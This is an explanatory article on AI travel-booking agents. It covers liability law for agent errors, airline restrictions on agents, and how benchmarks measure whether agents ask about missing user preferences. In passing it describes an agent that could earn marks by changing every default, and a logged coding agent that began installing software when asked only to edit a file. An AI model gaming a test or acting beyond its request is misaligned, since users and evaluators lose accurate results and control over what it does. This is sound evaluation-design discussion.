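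Article 8 binds sellers, not the developers of buying agents, but it is a good reason to prefer "Pay €640 and book" to "Book this trip?" It doesn't settle what happens when an agent clicks an airline's clearly labelled button and Ana never sees it. The airline could argue that it complied with the law, and Ana could argue that she never acknowledged the cost.

### Who bears the loss

In the United States, two parties' electronic agents can form a binding contract, such as a purchase, even if nobody was aware of the agents' actions or reviewed the resulting terms. This rule comes from section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted. The section also allows an agent to form a contract with a person. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic messages without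 a person reviewing each step.

Section 10 lets a person avoid a transaction that results from their own error in dealing with another party's electronic agent, but only if the agent gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. They must also promptly tell the other party about the error, follow reasonable instructions for returning what they received, and not have benefited from it.

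How this applies depends on where the mistake happened:

- If a traveller types the wrong date on an airline's website, section 10 could help, but not if the site showed a review page where they could have corrected it. Most booking sites do.
- If the traveller gives the right date and their own agent enters the wrong one, the traveller didn't make the error. Section 10 fits this case poorly.
- If the traveller gives their own agent the wrong date, they made the error, but while dealing with their own agent instead of the airline's. Section 10 doesn't seem to fit this case either.

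When section 10's specific rules don't apply, other law does, including the general law of mistake. American courts sometimes release a person from a contract because of their own mistake, for example if the other side had reason to know about it or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. An airline that receives an ordinary booking has no reason to suspect a mistake, so the traveller will often be stuck with the ticket.

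UETA treats electronic agents as tools whose users are generally responsible for the results. Its comments anticipate that artificial intelligence might one day produce agents that learn and act autonomously, and suggest that courts could interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly. That leaves a court some room to treat a modern agent differently, but the wording still favours the seller, who did nothing wrong.

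Card protection may not cover an agent's mistaken booking. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, but use by someone with actual, implied or apparent authority doesn't count as unauthorised. A bank could argue that an agent with an approved card has that authority even when it buys the wrong thing. The traveller could answer that their permission covered only the trip they asked for, and a signed mandate with clear limits would support that argument.

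The user's last remaining option is a claim against the agent's developer, which depends on the developer's terms and on what the user can prove. Developers could make this simpler by promising to pay for bookings that contradict the approved confirmation. They would then have a financial reason to check each booking against the confirmation before the agent pays. The promise would cover a wrong date but probably not a hotel that Ana approved and then disliked.

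### When the seller doesn't accept agents

Even a careful confirmation can't authorise an agent to use a website whose owner forbids it. On 11 November 2026, United Airlines said it would restrict third-party personal agents on its own platforms and through travel agencies and aggregators. The airline's *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) warns that sharing login details with an agent can expose sensitive information, and that agents may make unintended purchases, change accounts or spend frequent-flyer miles. It adds that automated actions could break federal rules. For instance, a person has to acknowledge at check-in that their bags contain no banned substances such as explosives.

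The check-in example doesn't explain a ban on booking, because an agent could buy the ticket and leave the declaration to the passenger. The concern about login details is stronger, but it applies mainly to agents that use the customer's password. Smalley (2026) reports in *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats* that Bank of America had warned its customers a week earlier never to share passwords with agents.

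United may also have a commercial reason. *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026) reports that chief executive Scott Kirby wants to avoid a new intermediary between the airline and its customers. An agent that compares every airline on price would be one. United could have both motives, since an agent that spends someone's miles by mistake causes trouble for the airline whatever its business strategy.

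The new contract prohibits using agents to make, change or service a ticket or to buy any other product. Schlappig (2026), in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*, quotes it as covering software that acts "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves its actions", so Ana's approval would make no difference. Cross reports that United also reserves the right to cancel reservations that break the rule, so the passenger would bear the consequences of the agent's choice of website.

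It is less clear whether agents may search for United flights. United's definition of an agent includes software that searches for flights, but the prohibition names only tickets and purchases. An agent that finds a United flight and gives its user the details to book in person may be within the rules, though United could read them more broadly or block the search.

Under its terms, American Airlines may also deny a customer access to its platforms if another party makes a reservation for them that breaks those terms. Service providers need the airline's express written permission to use the platforms at all.

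An agent should therefore check whether it may use a seller's site before it compares prices there, and tell the user if it has left an airline out. Otherwise, "the cheapest direct flight" in the confirmation might mean only the cheapest one that the agent was allowed to buy. If the user wants a flight from an airline that refuses agents, the agent can list the choices and let the user book the flight.

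### How much travellers want to hand over

Surveys suggest that many travellers would welcome this division of work. *AI ska boka om ditt flyg* (2026), an article from the Swedish news site Realtid, collects results from several of them. In a Booking.com survey of more than 37,000 people, 89% wanted to use AI to plan future trips, but only 12% were comfortable with it making decisions on its own. In another survey, of 3,250 travellers, 63% wanted AI to watch hotel prices, while 44% were comfortable with it planning their route.

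In a 2026 survey of more than 10,000 travellers by the airline association IATA, 49% overall had used AI to plan travel, compared with 35% of those in Europe.

None of these figures measures willingness to delegate payment. Someone who is uncomfortable with AI "making decisions" might still let it pay for a hotel they have chosen, and someone who lets it plan a route might never give it their card details. Booking.com and the airlines also have a commercial interest in how people book. A better survey would describe a particular purchase, including its price, cancellation terms and the point at which the agent asks for approval, and ask people whether they would let the agent handle it.

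## Testing an agent on missing preferences

Ana's confirmation lists the choices her agent made for her, but only Ana can say which are wrong. To measure how often an agent chooses wrongly, a developer needs requests for which the right choices are already known.

### Building the test

The usual method is to start from a complete request and remove details. Ana's might read, "Book me to Lisbon on the evening of 11 March, back on the 15th, with one checked bag, a window seat and a hotel under €130." The agent sees only "Book my trip to the Lisbon conference", and the tester keeps the rest as the answer key. There are four steps:

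1. Remove a detail and check that the removal matters.
2. Label where the agent could recover it.
3. Make the right answer differ from the pre-filled one.
4. Add a matching case that calls for the opposite action.

The first step needs a check because removing a detail doesn't always leave a gap. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, give the example of a request to find all users aged 18 to 34, which without the ages is still a complete request, but for something else. They therefore have agents attempt each shortened task several times without being able to ask questions. If the agents always fail, the detail was critical. If they always succeed, removing it was harmless because they could infer it. If every attempt ends in the same wrong result, the researchers check whether they have accidentally created a new task. Of 233 shortened office tasks, 146 lacked something critical, 54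 had varying results, 15 were harmless and 18 had become new tasks. The harmless ones are worth keeping because they show whether an agent asks needless questions.

Vague wording can be harder for agents to handle than a missing detail. Pu and colleagues found that phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, while leaving the detail out sometimes prompted them to ask a question. A test for Ana's agent could include one request for "a reasonable hotel" and another that doesn't mention the hotel.

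The labels separate details the agent can infer from those it must ask about, as in iPrefBench by Ning and colleagues. Ana's seat would be a poor test item because her history contains mixed evidence about her preference. The tester could rewrite that history to favour one side, but the item would then no longer test how the agent handles mixed evidence.

The third step catches agents that leave a default in place without noticing the choice. If the form defaults to no checked bag and Ana wants none, such an agent passes. But if the right answer always differs from the default, an agent can gain marks by changing every default it sees. Including a few items where the default is correct would expose this.

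For the fourth step, the tester writes two histories that lead to the same hotel request. In both, Ana's agent offers to book the nearest room under €130 without checking with her first. She accepts the offer in one history and changes the subject in the other. The agent should book in the first case and ask in the second.

### Scoring the questions

Suppose a set of tasks leaves out 40 details, of which 16 are ask-only. The agent makes ten requests for information, and six of them obtain an ask-only detail that it didn't already have. Then

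$$\text{Recall} = \frac{6}{16} = 37.5\%, \qquad \text{Precision} = \frac{6}{10} = 60\%.$$

The agent missed ten details that only the user could supply, and wasted four requests on repeats or on things it could have found out itself. Neither total includes the 24 inferable details, so the tester has to check those in the finished booking.

An agent can easily get a perfect score on one measure while scoring much lower on the other. If it asks about all 40 details, its recall is 100% but its precision is 40%. If it asks one necessary question and stops, its precision is 100% but its recall is about 6%.

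### Scoring the pairs

Now suppose the test has 100 matched pairs. The agent acts correctly in 90 of the accepted cases and asks correctly in 20 of the ignored ones. Its average over all 200 cases is 55%, but it gets both halves right in only 12 pairs:

| | Right in the ignored case | Wrong in the ignored case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right in the accepted case** | 12 | 78 | 90 |
| **Wrong in the accepted case** | 8 | 2 | 10 |
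| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The joint score is 12/100, or 0.12. In the 78 pairs at the top right, the agent probably acted both times, whether or not Ana had agreed. In the 8 pairs at the bottom left, it probably asked both times.

An agent that always acts would average 50%, but its joint score would be zero because it would fail the case in each pair where it should not act.

An agent that decided by coin toss whether to act or ask, and then did so properly, would get both halves right in a quarter of pairs. In their study of ignored proposals, Chen and colleagues found that the best score with existing memory systems was 0.23, slightly below this baseline. A score under 0.25 usually means that the agent leans heavily towards acting or asking, and the separate totals show which.

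### What four tests add

*LHAW* measures how much an agent gains from each question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 39% of 100 shortened tool-use tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had nobody to ask, and 71% when it could ask a simulated user. It asked 186 questions over the 300 attempts, so the 32-point gain works out to 0.17 percentage points per question. GPT-5.2 also gained 32 points but asked more than twice as many questions, so it gained only 0.07 points per question.

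This measure can favour an agent that asks too little. In the earlier calculation for Ana's trip, her answer about the budget was worth €32 and her answer about the day €24. An agent that asks only about the budget gains €32 per question, while one that asks about both gains an average of €28. But if each question costs €2, asking both leaves Ana €52 better off, compared with €30 for asking only about the budget.

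*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) adds gaps that appear while the agent is working. In their example, a user asks an agent to exchange a shirt for a larger size. The agent finds several shirts in the order history, then learns that the larger size is out of stock, and might also find that the price has risen. Each discovery calls for a different message to the user. The test has 516 tasks, and the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, completed 48.6% of them.

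Its main score requires the agent to ask every expected question but doesn't penalise extra ones, because some may be sensible questions that the researchers didn't foresee. This is fairer to agents that ask such questions, but it also lets an agent score well while asking its user too many. Some agents asked the right questions but still failed, either because they put several in one message and then matched the answers to the wrong questions, or because they followed the answer and forgot an earlier requirement.

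*VitaBench 2.0* adds preferences that change from one task to the next. Its 56 simulated users have more than 2,000 preferences between them. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average success rate, 50%, but succeeded in all four attempts on only 34% of tasks. The Claude models averaged 46.0% on the test's personalisation measure and 27.4% on tasks where they had to notice that information was missing and obtain it.

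These three tests also measured what happens when the agent receives the answers at the start. The figures are success rates in percent:

| Test and agent | Nobody answers | Normal test | Answers given at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| LHAW tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 | 47 | 78 | 100 |
| AppWorld-UL, GPT-5.5 | 12.8 | 41.8 | 78.1 |
| VitaBench 2.0, Claude models | – | 46.0 | 51.2 |

The rows aren't comparable. Pu and colleagues chose tasks that Opus 4.5 could already do, which explains the 100%. In AppWorld-UL, the middle score also requires the agent to have asked every expected question, so having to ask lowers task success by somewhat less than 36 points. In the last row, the Claude models failed nearly half the time even when given the user's true preferences, so better questions alone wouldn't fix most of those failures.

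*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) hides the user's profile and shows the agent only a log of past phone use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 44.2% of tasks that depended on the user's preferences, compared with 94.4% of easy and 70.8% of hard tasks with complete instructions. Two-thirds of its failures on the preference tasks occurred because it asked for too little clarification.

KnowU-Bench also has 64 tasks with no user request, in which the agent must decide whether to act, propose something or stay silent. One large Qwen model correctly stayed silent 73.7% of the time but acted in only 31.8% of the cases that called for action. After a user refused a proposal, even the most restrained agent stopped only 83.3% of the time.

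### Simulated users and real ones

A language model plays the user in all four tests. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes. They had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time.

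The simulated customers were more cooperative. About 15% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's, and 29% were short, compared with 1%. Real customers also complained more when something went wrong. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to behave more like a person, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. (Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.)

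Subtracting a fixed amount from every simulated result wouldn't correct the error, because in one study simulation overstated the agent's success on some tasks and understated it on others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on 18 of the same shopping tasks, with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent succeeded with 39.0% of the American participants on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, and with 30.8% of them on tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation. Part of that second gap may be chance, because the researchers put a task in the never-succeeded group after only five failed runs. Across all difficulty levels, the simulated and human success rates in the US differed by 15.1 percentage points on average.

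The result also depends on which model plays the user. In *HAS-Bench* (2026), GPT-4.1's success rate as the agent ranged from 26.7% to 40.0% across four simulators. It did better with each of them than with no user to consult, so the finding that consulting a user helps is more reliable than the estimate of how much. AppWorld-UL's scores varied less, from 39.2% to 44.5% with three simulators, probably because its simulated user can only answer from a prepared list.

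Tests of missing preferences may be too harsh because their simulated users are usually told not to volunteer anything. A real Ana, asked about her luggage, might add that she has to arrive by the evening, which would help an agent that hadn't asked about her arrival time. The tests may also be too easy, because a real Ana might stop replying. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated shoppers with real purchase outcomes and found that the simulators couldn't reproduce real shoppers' loss of interest. An agent that asks eight questions may therefore do well in a test but lose its user in practice.

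Most simulated users also know what they want from the start, a limitation Saracay and colleagues criticize. The simulator in *AcCoRD* partly addresses this by revealing certain preferences only after the agent mentions the relevant feature, but the researchers still fix those preferences before the conversation begins.

Developers check their simulators' replies. Ning and colleagues found that 96.6% of their simulated user's replies were accurate and answered only the question. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues judged 308 of 312 replies to be plausible for a person with the same knowledge. These checks show that the simulators follow their assigned roles well, but real users may not have the same knowledge or patience. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

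### Who decides whether the agent succeeded

Language models often grade the results too. They seem fairly reliable when the answer is a checkable fact, such as whether the agent booked a table for five. In iPrefBench, the model judge agreed with people on 95.7% of individual criteria. The judge was Claude Sonnet 5, which also played the user and was one of the agents tested, but the results were consistent when a Gemini model was the judge. The check in KnowU-Bench was much smaller, with four experts rating 26 runs.

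Model judges do worse at predicting whether a user is satisfied. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four judges could predict which parts of a personalised research tool's output its users had disliked. They did no better than a rule that always gives the most common answer. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed and how willing people would be to use it again, and slightly underrated its success at the tasks.

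Fixed rules can also misjudge a run. The customer-service test marks a run by comparing the final database with the expected one. Users counted 70.6% of the failed runs as successes, and 33% of the passed runs as failures or only partial successes. The rule can reject a different but acceptable solution, while a customer who reads "Your flight is booked" can't see whether the database has the right date. For Ana's trip, a rule could check the dates and the price, and Ana could judge whether the hotel suits her.

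### One persona and an invented price

All 130 tasks in iPrefBench involve one fictional person, Jordan, so an agent that happens to guess Jordan's tastes well gains on many tasks at once. KnowU-Bench has four fictional people, and an agent's score can depend on which one it is helping. Seed 2.0 Pro, a ByteDance model, scored 71.3% for the researcher and 48.5% for the grandmother.

Real users differ in ways that simulators may miss. In the American part of Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results were also less accurate for the second group, with an average error of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for the first. A test with a single simulated user would not show that results differ between these groups.

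When testers penalise an agent for taking up a user's time, they usually invent the size of the penalty. In *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, asking about everything had a lower net utility than never asking because the penalty for questions and disclosure came to about 0.17 per question. A penalty below 0.07 would reverse the order, even with no change in the agents' behaviour. Testers can deal with this by publishing results for a range of penalties.

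Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when Pu and colleagues described the user as waiting to help, and 124 when they described the user as a busy executive. The agent can therefore respond to a description of the user's time. But Pu and colleagues don't quantify how much a question burdens the user, so the test can't show whether 124 questions was the right number.

### What logs from real use could add

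Logs from deployed agents record real people working on real tasks. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects sessions with coding agents, including corrections, rejected work and interruptions. In one session, a user asked the agent to update a text file, and it began installing software. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

Such a message shows that something went wrong but not what the user would have preferred. *LiveAsset* (2026) examined 331 messages from these sessions in which users corrected or clarified something. In 40.8% of them, the user pointed out a problem without stating any requirement. A log from Ana's agent would be similarly ambiguous:

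| Event in the log | Possible agent error | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ana changes the seat | It guessed wrong | She is travelling with a colleague |
| She cancels the hotel | It chose a poor one | The conference has moved |
| She leaves a question unanswered | It asked too much | She was busy |

*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) adds that a user who leaves a suggestion unanswered may have a preference they haven't yet put into words. Training on such signals has had mixed results. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that using the content of users' feedback improved a model's answers to short questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

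An agent can make many mistakes and still receive few complaints. *UXBench* (2026) looked for signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 conversations with AI assistants. It found 65 clicks on "dislike" and 199 complaints, but 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones. The method identifies repeated requests only by similar wording, so some may not reflect dissatisfaction, but the difference is too large to ignore.

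Complaints about a booking agent also depend on how visible its mistakes are. Suppose one agent books the wrong day in 10 of 1,000 trips, and every affected traveller complains. Another overlooks a cheaper, equally good hotel in 200 of 1,000 trips, but only one in 50 of the affected travellers finds out and complains. The first agent gets ten complaints and the second gets four.

A developer could estimate the hidden errors with an experiment on choices that are free to change. The agent would tell half its users, picked at random, which seat it had chosen, and say nothing to the others. If 12% of the first group changed the seat and 1% of the second did, about 11% of the second group probably have a seat they would have changed if told. Some people may change a seat just because the agent mentioned it, so the developer should also ask a sample of those who changed seats why they did.
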